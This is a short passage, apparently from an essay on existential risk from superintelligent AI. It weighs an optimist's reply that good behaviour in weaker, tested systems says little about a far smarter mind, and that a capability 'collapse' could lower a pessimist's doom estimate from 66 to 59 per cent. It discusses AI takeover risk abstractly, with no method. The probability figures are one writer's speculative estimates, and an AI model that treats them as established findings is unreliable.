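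An optimist could reply that testing removes only the failures that show up in tests. Nobody has observed a mind far more intelligent than a human, so the good behaviour of weaker systems is limited evidence about how such a mind would cope with doubt, conflicting values or its own size. An obstacle that would appear only at that level might affect every system at once, and developers might need decades to understand it. The optimist also doesn't have to claim that collapse is likely, because even a 10 per cent chance that it would save humanity when everything else had failed would lower the pessimist's estimate from 66 to 59 per cent.
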